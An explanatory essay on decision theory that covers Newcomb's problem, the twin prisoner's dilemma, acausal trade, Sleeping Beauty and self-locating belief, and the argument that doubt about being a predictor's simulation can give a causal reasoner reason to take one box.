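# Uncertainty about being a copy or a simulation as a causal reason to cooperate with agents one cannot reach

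## Causal reasoning, correlated choices and not knowing which copy one is

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. The two theories usually agree, because an act is normally a sign of a good outcome only when it helps cause that outcome. They disagree when an act is correlated with something valuable that it does not cause.

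An evidential reasoner may cooperate with a partner even when neither can affect the other, if their choices tend to match. A causal reasoner normally refuses, since cooperating would mean giving something up without causing any benefit in return. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this refusal rests on an unstated assumption that the reasoner knows which agent it is. If it might be a copy, or a simulation run to predict the original agent's choice, then its own choice could causally affect the partner's decision.

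### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows these rules and the predictor's record.

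| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. An evidential reasoner calculates how much money to expect given each act. The expected amount is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. A causal reasoner starts from the fact that the million is either already in the opaque box or not. If its credence that the million is there is *p*, it expects $1,000,000 × *p* from one-boxing and $1,000 more than that from two-boxing. It therefore takes both boxes, whatever the value of *p* and however accurate the predictor is.

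People have disagreed about Newcomb's problem from the start. In 1974 Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers, of which 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that the problem is unusual because it rewards irrationality.

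Nozick's comments also include a case that motivates a causal theory. A man knows that his father is either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who was healthy. The gene for the disease also produces a bent for scholarship. The man would mildly prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the man's career has no influence on who his father is. An evidential reasoner can answer that the man's *preference* for scholarship is already evidence that he has the gene, and that the choice adds none. Still, the case shows that the causal theorist cares about whether an act affects the state of the world, as opposed to one's estimate of it.

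Philosophers call a decision *Newcomblike* when something valuable depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on something else that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it.

### Twins and distant trading partners

A Newcomblike problem does not need a superhuman predictor. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) presents the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000. Leaving it counts as cooperating, and taking it counts as defecting. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. For each prisoner, the other's choice plays the role of Newcomb's prediction, because it determines whether he gets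 the million and he cannot influence it.

In the *twin* Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players think so much alike that each is almost certain they will make the same choice. An evidential reasoner cooperates because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin will too, whereas a causal reasoner defects. Lewis, a causal theorist, held that defecting is rational however alike the partners are, and however sure they are of deciding alike, because neither partner's choice affects the other's.

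The two theories can disagree even when the prisoners are only slightly alike. If a prisoner thinks that his partner will match him with probability *r*, whatever he chooses, then cooperating has the higher evidential value when *r* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is when *r* is above 0.5005. Lewis concluded that even quite a poor replica of a person, such as an ordinary fellow prisoner, can be enough for a Newcomb problem.

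*Acausal trade* extends this to agents who need not resemble each other. It is mutual benefit between agents who cannot interact, each acting on what it expects of the other. For example, two societies might be so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One wants forests to flourish, the other wants its kind of music played, and neither cares where. Each can do what the other wants at home, which sets back its own aims by *c* and advances the other's by *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. If both help, each gains *b* − *c* compared with neither helping. They cannot make promises, check on each other or retaliate, so the exchange could work only if each understands the other well enough to predict what it will do.

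An evidential reasoner compares the chance that the other side helps, given that it helps itself, with the chance given that it does not. If the difference between those two chances, multiplied by *b*, is more than *c*, it helps. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 10, a difference of more than ten percentage points is enough. (Lewis's prisoners fit the same pattern, with *c* at $1,000 and *b* at $1,000,000.)

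A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other side helping. Helping is then worth *pb* − *c* and not helping is worth *pb*, so it declines. It declines even if it expects a partner who foresees this refusal to refuse as well, because it cannot affect the partner's forecast, right or wrong. With that forecast held fixed, it saves *c* by not using its land for other people's forests.

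All of this assumes that the reasoner knows it is the agent in front of the boxes, or the society at this end of the gap, and not a simulation inside someone else's forecast. To work out what follows without that knowledge, one needs an account of how to form beliefs about where one is.

### Sleeping Beauty

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world is like. Someone could know every fact in the history books and still not know that today is Tuesday. The standard test case comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel the same to her, and she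 knows the whole arrangement. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. She might be in any of three positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, since the two awakenings feel the same and the same facts about the world hold on both days. So the two tails positions deserve equal credence. Elga then points out that the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, because they always wake her on Monday. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the coin is fair and nobody would have tossed it yet. So Monday-heads and Monday-tails also deserve equal credence. All three positions are therefore equally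 likely, and only one of them involves heads.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, because Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Elga conceded that the change from 1/2 to 1/3 is peculiar, since Beauty neither receives news about the world nor suffers a cognitive lapse before she wakes on Monday. He explained the change by arguing that her place in time has become relevant to the coin, because the coin could not have landed heads if she were waking on Tuesday.

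Each answer comes from a rule that also covers other cases, including those where an agent's instances are copies in different places rather than awakenings on different days.

*Thirding* sets the credence in being at location *s* to the expected number of instances of oneself at *s* divided by the expected number of instances everywhere. The rule is also called generalised thirding or the self-indication assumption (SIA). Before Elga wrote, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) had adopted the same rule in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, under the name of "consistent" beliefs. They motivated it by long-run frequency, with the credence in *s* equal to the share of visits that would be to *s* if someone went through the problem again and again.

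Under *halfing*, an agent keeps its prior credence in each world that contains at least one instance of its situation, and divides that credence equally among the instances there. If the evidence rules out some worlds, the agent scales up its credences in the remaining worlds proportionally so that they sum to one. Halfing is a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

| Beauty's possible position | Expected number of awakenings | Credence by thirding | Credence by halfing |
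|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday, tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The gap widens with the number of instances. If tails meant a thousand awakenings, a thirder would wake with credence 1/1001 in heads, while a halfer's credence would still be 1/2. But the rules agree whenever every possible world contains the same number of instances. Under either rule, an agent certain that it has exactly one indistinguishable copy should give probability 1/2 to being the copy.

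*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) explains that Lewis's version of halfing is slightly different. Under the rule just defined, if the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, her credence in heads stays at 1/2, since both worlds contain a Monday awakening. Lewis instead removed the Tuesday row of the table and rescaled the rest, which gives 2/3. Conitzer recounts an objection to this by Kai Draper and Joel Pust. For example, on Sunday, Beauty would pay $30 for a ticket worth $60 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she would pay $40 for a ticket worth $60 if it lands heads. She would then have spent $70 on tickets that are certain to return $60.

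The dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams, and uses principles that Lewis's followers accept to argue that her credence in heads should fall below 1/2 when the researchers wake her.

### Judging a way of choosing

An agent who cannot tell its possible positions apart cannot plan different actions for different positions. It must instead choose a *policy*, a single way of choosing that applies in all of them. A policy may involve chance, so "one-box" and "toss a coin and two-box on heads" are both policies.

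The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected value when judged before the agent enters the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver problem illustrates this. A driver must leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, but the two exits look the same to him and he will not remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability *q* at each exit, his expected value is 4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*², which is greatest at *q* = 2/3. His best policy is therefore to leave with probability 1/3 at any exit he meets, which has an expected value of 4/3, compared with 1 for always driving on.

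In Newcomb's problem, the ex ante optimal policy is to one-box. This assumes that we judge a policy by what we should expect, including the predictor's prediction, given that the agent has that policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explicitly use this evidential standard in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* On a causal standard, the best policy would depend on when it is judged. If the predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner judging at any later time would favour two-boxing.

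A policy is *ratifiable* if a causal reasoner who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. The expectation matters because the effects of an act can depend on what the agent does elsewhere. For example, driving past the first exit is worth 4 to a driver who will leave at the second, and 1 to a driver who will not. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable for an agent who knows that it is facing the real boxes, since an agent who expects to two-box would lose $1,000 by one-boxing instead. One-boxing is not ratifiable for that agent, because even if it firmly expects to one-box, it sees that it could gain $1,000 by taking both boxes.

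So a causal reasoner that knows which copy it is cannot, on reflection, stick to the policy it would have wanted itself to follow beforehand. Some defenders of CDT accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while insisting that actually one-boxing is a mistake.

There may be another way out, which Lewis came close to in 1979. He wrote that the predictive process "par excellence" is simulation, in which the predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watches whether it takes the thousand. Lewis used the replica only to show that a fellow prisoner is a kind of predictor, and he still recommended defection. But a good enough replica could not tell that it was one, and its choice does cause the million to arrive or not. The question is whether doubt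 about being the replica can give a causal reasoner a causal reason to cooperate.

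## The argument that you may be the predictor's simulation

The argument that it can is easiest to state for Newcomb's problem. It has five premises:

1. The predictor forecasts your choice by running a simulation of you as you face the boxes. It fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box.
2. The simulation's situation seems to it just as yours seems to you, so you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real chooser.
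3. You should therefore give some credence *p* to being the simulation.
4. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or to leave it empty.
5. Whichever of the two you are, you care about how much money the real chooser gets.

If *p* is large enough, a causal reasoner should therefore take one box. This argument is the *simulation route* to cooperation. Critics dispute the first two premises because a predictor may not need a model so detailed that you could be it. They also dispute the last premise because a simulation that ends as soon as it has chosen may not care about someone else's winnings.

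### How large the credence must be

One-boxing gets the real chooser $1,000,000 more than two-boxing would if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are the real chooser. If *p* is the probability that you are the simulation, the expected gain from one-boxing is *p* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is positive for any *p* above 1/1001. At *p* = 1/2 the gain is $499,500.

The threshold is this low only because the prizes are so unequal. With *t* in the transparent box and a possible *M* in the opaque one, taking only the opaque box is better if *p* exceeds *t*/(*M* + *t*). If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 1/3, and someone with a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation should take both boxes.

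The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out what the real chooser receives in each of the four situations you might be in:

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the real chooser will take one box | You are the simulation, and the real chooser will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
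| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the first two columns, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as in the ordinary problem. In the other two, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 more, whatever the real chooser does. Neither act is better in every column, so a causal reasoner has to weigh the columns by their probabilities.

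Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and you are 99 per cent confident that the other one takes one box. If you are the simulation, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010 to the real chooser, and two-boxing is worth $10. If you are real, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. The averages are $995,005 for one-boxing and $495,505 for two-boxing. If you were instead 99 per cent confident that the other chooser takes both boxes, the averages would be $505,495 and $5,995. One-boxing is ahead by $499,500 in both cases, because the other chooser's act adds the same amount to both of your options.

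An evidential reasoner also takes one box here. Neal calculates the advantage of one-boxing for this reasoner as $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the probability that the two choosers act alike. When *R* is close to 1, this is larger than the causal figure of $499,500, because the evidential reasoner also counts the other chooser's likely agreement. The two figures are compatible because the real chooser ends up $999,000 richer if both choosers take one box instead of two, which is $499,500 per choice. When *R* is 1/2, neither choice is evidence about the other, and the evidential figure is also $499,500.

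If a predictor can simulate you, there may also be no real chooser at all. Neal sets this possibility aside, and it makes little difference to the calculation. If nobody will ever receive any money, one-boxing and two-boxing are both worth nothing, so only the other possibilities count. One-boxing is still better as long as the probability that you are the simulation that decides a real prediction is more than a thousandth of the probability that you are the real chooser.

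### Origins of the argument

At least three people thought of the argument independently. In about 1986, Neal wrote a paper on it, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it on his blog in November 2005, and a blogger called Count Iblis did so a month later.

Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a predictor that knows you as well as you know yourself contains another copy of you. He also argued that predicting this one choice would take a complete simulation, because you could base the choice on anything in your memory. In his example, the chooser counts the letters in the name of a childhood summer camp, the name of a counsellor and the words "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson reasoned that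 a predictor that can reliably foresee that choice can foresee anything else about the chooser. He called the task "you-complete", after the problems in computer science whose solution would solve every other problem in their class.

One reader objected that this was a familiar kind of inconsistency over time, because the best disposition to have just before the predictor collects its last data is not the best act once you are choosing. Aaronson agreed, but replied that the problem is strange because "those two moments in time are postulated to be identical". If the simulation is good enough, you cannot tell whether the predictor still has data to collect. He returned to the idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), describing the real and simulated choosers as "tethered together" by common interests.

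Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, relied on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an accurate enough simulation of you is a second conscious being. Neal suggested that the simulation might want the opaque box to be full because it sympathises with the real chooser, or because it had meant all along to give the money to charity. Someone who wants the charity to have the money need not care which of the two choosers wins it.

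Neal also used the argument to answer one of Nozick's. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he would advise you to take both, so Nozick's argument concludes that you should do what you know he would say. Neal replied that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will tell you to take one box.

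Critch (2017), in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, went further and called it a logical fallacy to be certain that you are not in the simulation, giving the credence as exactly 1/2. He also applied the argument to everyday trust. Someone who offers you a valuable opportunity has usually first tried to work out whether you would abuse it. When you are later tempted to abuse it, Critch suggested, you might be a figure in that person's imagination, and your choice might be settling whether you get the opportunity. It is much less plausible that you are an acquaintance's rough impression of you than a full simulation, but high stakes can partly make up for this. By the formula above, if the opportunity is worth a hundred times what you would gain by abusing it, a credence of just under one per cent is enough to favour not abusing it.

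A mathematics student later rediscovered the argument in a forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which explicitly states two of its assumptions. The first is that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. The second is that an agent that knew it was a simulation would act for the benefit of its real counterpart, and the student conceded that the theory might fail here. Neal replied to the post with references to the earlier versions.

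### The order of events

Some readers of that post thought it brought in backward causation, in which a choice affects something that has already happened. The student answered them by listing the events in order. The predictor picks a person, A, scans A's mind, and starts a simulation, B. It falsely tells B that the boxes are already set. B chooses, and the predictor uses that choice to decide whether to fill the real box. A then faces the boxes and chooses. B's choice affects the later prediction but A's does not, and neither chooser affects what the other does. The chooser does not know whether it is A or B, but in either case its choice affects only later events.

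A reader still objected that the real decision is "entangled" with an earlier observation. Neal replied in the thread that there is no need to think of it that way. One can treat A and B as two people making two decisions, which will probably turn out the same if the simulation is good. He added that people can often influence someone else's decision only if that person has not yet made it. For example, you might have the chance to send a committee a letter supporting a friend without knowing whether the committee has already met. A causal reasoner sends the letter if the good it might do, multiplied by the chance that it will arrive in time, outweighs the trouble of writing it.

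Unlike the committee case, which involves ignorance about the world, the simulation case involves ignorance about who you are. Neal argued that this is ordinary too, since someone might know from family lore that they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. The comparison is imperfect because the descendant could find the answer in a full family tree, while you could have a full description of the experiment and still be unsure whether you were A or B. The simulation argument therefore needs a rule for self-locating belief, though thirding and halfing both give *p* = 1/2 when there is exactly one simulation.

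A causal theorist could accept all this but say that it is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which the chooser is supposed to know that the boxes are already set. Neal argues that if one insists on that condition, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, because only a simulation could be so accurate. He still recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about people of the chooser's type and is right, say, 80 per cent of the time, and he recommends defecting in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. He aims to defend causal decision theory, and the simulation argument helps by removing what he considers the most intuitive case against it, in which the predictor is almost never wrong.

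### Being an instance or being an algorithm

Other writers have argued for one-boxing by changing what counts as the agent. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation that may run in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the output is "one-box", the simulation and the real chooser both take one box, and the real chooser gets $1,000,000. If it is "two-box", the real chooser gets $1,000. The agent compares these two amounts without asking whether it is the simulation or the real chooser.

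Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), stays closer to ordinary causation. He extends the causal theorist's model to include how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its action. As Neal reads him, the agent has in effect already decided before the predictor makes its forecast, even if it has never thought about the question, and deliberating afterwards only reveals that decision. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion.

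Cooper and colleagues group these proposals with one by Gary Drescher and distinguish them all from the simulation route. In these proposals, the agent influences both its physical choice and the prediction, in some sense that goes beyond mere evidence, whereas on the simulation route an instance can influence only one of the two.

Aaronson's original version did not fully separate the two ideas. A reader joked that he would assume he was the simulation and take one box, so that the real him could take both. Aaronson answered that the real chooser would also take one box, because the simulation is "the same" person. The simulation argument does not need that claim, because the real chooser cannot tell that it is real and so makes the same calculation as the simulation and takes one box.

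Neal argues that the claim is mistaken, using a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose. The real chooser and the simulations may each randomise, taking one box with probability *q*. The real chooser's expected winnings are highest when *q* is about 0.99983, at about eight cents more than $1,000,000. A causal reasoner inside the problem arrives at the same value. It has credence 1/4 in being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000, and credence 3/4 in being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The expected loss and gain from one-boxing balance at that value of *q*. The extra eight cents come from the rare occasions when the real chooser takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one, which could not happen if they were a single person making a single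 choice.

This is a good objection to treating the choosers as one person. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their function could output "randomise with probability *q*" and would settle on the same *q*.

The simulation argument and Yudkowsky and Soares's approach recommend the same choices in these cases, but a causal theorist would have to accept different things to use each one. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on influence through a shared function. This is not causation in the ordinary sense, since a function has no location and exerts no force, and a strict causal theorist can refuse to count it. The simulation argument uses only ordinary causation, but it works only if the simulation cares about the real chooser's money. Yudkowsky and Soares's approach doesn't require this, because even a wholly selfish real chooser does better if the function's output is "one-box". It also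 doesn't require the predictor to recreate the whole person. A predictor might be able to work out which boxes you will take without knowing what you will doodle while you think. For Yudkowsky and Soares, that is enough reason to take one box, but the simulation argument gives a causal theorist a reason only if they could be whatever the predictor used to work out their choice.

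## Whether a predictor's model is somewhere you could be

Only some methods of prediction involve anything you could mistake yourself for. A predictor might read one of your genes at birth, or it might run a copy of your brain in a copy of the room. The simulation argument fails for the gene and is most likely to work for the copied brain. People disagree about the methods in between, and about how accurate a predictor can be without running something close to a copy.

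### Ways to predict a choice

The philosopher John Pollock, whose example Neal discusses, imagined that one variant of a gene inclines people to take one box and another inclines them to take both. The predictor tests the gene and fills the opaque box accordingly. A gene doesn't deliberate, so nobody deliberating about the boxes could be the gene, and a causal reasoner takes both boxes. The predictor is also easy to beat if, as Pollock first supposed, the gene affects only people's inclinations and anyone who thinks the problem through takes both boxes. If half of these people have the one-boxing variant, they leave with $501,000 on average. Neal objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because people who expect that much do not think that if they take both boxes, the opaque box is probably empty.

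A predictor may do better with statistics about similar people. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps from using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, but the townspeople don't know which. That is accurate enough for evidential and causal reasoners to disagree, even though a library record, like a gene, is not something a person could be.

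If the agent is a computer program, a predictor might prove from its source code what it will do. Such a proof can be right every time without containing any of the program's deliberation. Suppose a program weighs arguments for an hour and then returns "one box" regardless of its conclusion. Someone who reads the last line of the code knows the choice without running the program. Most programs are harder to analyze, and for some, running them may be the quickest way to find the output.

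A coarse model goes through something like deliberation. A friend predicting your choice might imagine you hesitating, remembering how much you hate to leave money behind, and reaching for both boxes. But the imagined version of you lacks most of your memories and sensations. You can recall your phone number and feel the floor under your feet, and your friend probably imagined neither. That is a good reason to think you are not the imagined version, unless it could be wrong about how detailed its own experience is.

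Full emulation with the same inputs removes that reason. In Neal's version, the predictor scans your brain and body and then simulates your thoughts faster than you can have them. It must simulate the room too, and seal the real one off from the outside world, since anything that reaches you there could affect your thinking. (If its computer is too slow, it can slow you down instead, for example with a strong gravitational field.)

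Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. An imperfect copy might be enough, depending on how much of the brain's fine detail matters to thought, which nobody knows. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like you, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Programs on ordinary computers avoid this problem, because computers are designed so that their states can be copied exactly.

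### Whether accuracy requires simulation

If only a full emulation could predict people almost perfectly, anyone who faced an almost perfect predictor would have reason to believe that a simulation of them exists. Aaronson argued for this premise with his letter-counting example, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same point that you can beat a predictor that cannot model some process inside you by tying your choice to that process. For example, you might take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Neal describes whether the sum is even as effectively random to you until you work it out.

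Neal reaches the same conclusion by asking how a statistical predictor could improve. It could sort people into finer and finer categories, down to the strengths of the connections between their brain cells. But at that level no earlier participant is much like you, so past records help little unless the predictor understands how a brain with your connections works. Some choices will depend on accidents, such as whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks a predictor could not be right 99.99 per cent of the time without following people's thoughts in detail.

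These are good arguments about a predictor that can foresee any choice, however the chooser makes it, but a predictor can have a good record without that ability. People with a million dollars at stake seldom choose by consulting their phone numbers, and if 9,999 in 10,000 of them choose for reasons that an interview would reveal, an interviewer could be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The predictor can also penalise tricks, as it does in Nozick's original version, where it leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise. It then has to foresee only that the chooser will use a trick, not what the trick will lead them to choose. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to a rule against reasoning with logarithms. But the rule is coherent, and someone who plays under it has less reason to infer a simulation from the predictor's success.

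Even a predictor that models every relevant process may not create someone you could be. To foresee the phone number trick, a predictor has to know your number and know that you will use the trick, but it may not have to contain someone who does the sum. In 2006 Neal put the burden of proof on those who take the paradox seriously, asking them for at least a hint of how prediction could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. The proof about source code is such a hint, though only for programs. Philosophers of mind also debate whether predicting people involves simulating them, but Cooper and colleagues find it unclear what that debate implies about where you might be.

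Some opponents of causal decision theory reply that one-boxing seems right whether or not the predictor uses a simulation. Suppose you practise with toy money, trying elaborate arguments and last-second changes of mind, and the opaque box is always full if you take it alone and empty if you take both. When you then play for real money, you would probably take one box because of those results, without wondering which copy you are. If those results are why one-boxing is rational, the simulation argument gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and it will give the wrong answer when the predictor uses genes or statistics.

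Neal thinks two-boxing is the right answer there. He attributes the appeal of one-boxing to what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking", to which people are prone when they are uncertain about the situation. The practice rounds give him some support, because a predictor that foresees every trick is the kind most likely to run a detailed model. If it could foresee only serious choices, your tricks would soon reveal that, and the practice rounds would be much less persuasive. But the predictor might still be excellent when the money is real, and a critic who cares about the correlation in the real case will still take one box.

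### Having the same experience

Suppose the predictor does use some kind of model. One natural criterion is that you could be the model only if it has experiences just like the ones you are having now. Neal combines this criterion with functionalism, so a detailed enough simulation qualifies.

Someone who rejects functionalism may think that the simulation would be a *zombie*, something that behaves like a person but has no experience. You know that you are not a zombie, so you would know that you were not the simulation. Neal says that you should then treat the predictor as if it used statistics. This concedes a lot, because if functionalism is false, a zombie simulation might be as accurate as a conscious one, and a causal reasoner would take both boxes even against a nearly perfect predictor. The zombie would also go through the same reasoning, including the step "I know that I am not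 a zombie", and take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty.

The experience criterion excludes a lookup table, which lists situations with a choice beside each. The predictor finds your situation and reads off the choice, and hardly anyone would say the table has experiences. But if whoever filled in the table ran a conscious simulation of you in each situation, you might be in one of those simulations, and your choice would cause the entry that later decides what goes into the box. So one has to consider how the predictor got the table as well as how it uses it.

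A model might also predict your choice correctly by different reasoning. For example, you might take one box out of caution, while the model takes one box after multiplying probabilities. If its thoughts feel different from yours, it does not share your experience. Functionalism alone does not settle how much the reasoning can differ before the experience does, because a functionalist can describe a mind inference by inference or only by its inputs and outputs.

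Neal considers a related case in which an AI and its duplicate run on two computers in identical artificial environments. He leaves open whether there would be two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, it is hard to see what the AI would be unsure of when it wondered which of the two it was.

### Having the same evidence

On a different criterion, you could be the model if your evidence does not rule it out. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain who is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the same letter, and the Force will torture him if he does not surrender within ten minutes. Dr. Evil does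 not care what happens to duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he should think he is just as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil.

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but Dup seems to remember this too, so Dr. Evil cannot use the memory to work out which of them he is. Similarly, you may remember arriving at the predictor's building this morning, but an accurate simulation of you would seem to remember it too.

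Elga's general principle is "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as "you, now". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals' states feel exactly alike.

To defend the principle, Elga considers a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel the same. The argument goes as follows:

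1. On waking, Al's credence in heads should be 10 per cent, since he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
3. If he learned instead that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10 per cent.

The last two steps imply that "tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" deserve the same credence, since "heads and I am Al" gets 10 per cent of the combined credence when paired with either one. Tails has 90 per cent in total, so each gets 45 per cent. "Heads and I am Al" then gets 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al should therefore be as confident that he is Al as that he is the duplicate.

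The third step is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a case in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what step 3 describes, and Elga holds that waking is no evidence about the coin. An objector can reply that if Al should trust his memories of being Al, he should conclude on waking that the coin landed heads. Insisting that waking is no evidence seems to assume that Al should already think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, which is what Elga set out to prove.

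In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that principles of this sort usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk involves definite probabilities, as with a fair coin, while uncertainty does not. Dr. Evil may have no idea whether he is the original or the duplicate and still not be justified in assigning each a probability of 1/2. The simulation argument doesn't need exactly 1/2, because with Newcomb's usual prizes, any credence above 1/1001 that you are the simulation is enough. But if ignorance of who you are doesn't support any particular probability, you can't calculate the expected gain that the argument relies on.

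Elga limits his principle to individuals in the same possible world so that it doesn't require you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body. If you are sure that the predictor runs one simulation whose experiences match yours, the principle implies that your credence in being that simulation should be 1/2. It doesn't determine how much credence to give a mere suspicion that the predictor runs one.

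But even a slight suspicion that such a simulation exists can be enough to justify taking one box. If your credence that it exists is *s*, your credence in being it should be *s*/2 by halfing and *s*/(1 + *s*) by thirding. Both are above the required 1/1001 once *s* is above about 0.2 per cent. The same calculation applies to doubts about functionalism, so a causal reasoner who thinks there is only a one per cent chance that simulations are conscious should still take one box from a predictor that uses them. With $500,000 in the transparent box, *s* would have to be above 2/3 by halfing, or 1/2 by thirding.

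A lookup table fails the evidence criterion because it has no apparent memories or perceptions that could match yours. A model that reasons differently from you may pass, because it could share your memories, see the same room, and diverge from you only as it thinks. Noticing that you are being cautious helps you tell whether you are the model only if you know how the model reasons, and usually you do not.

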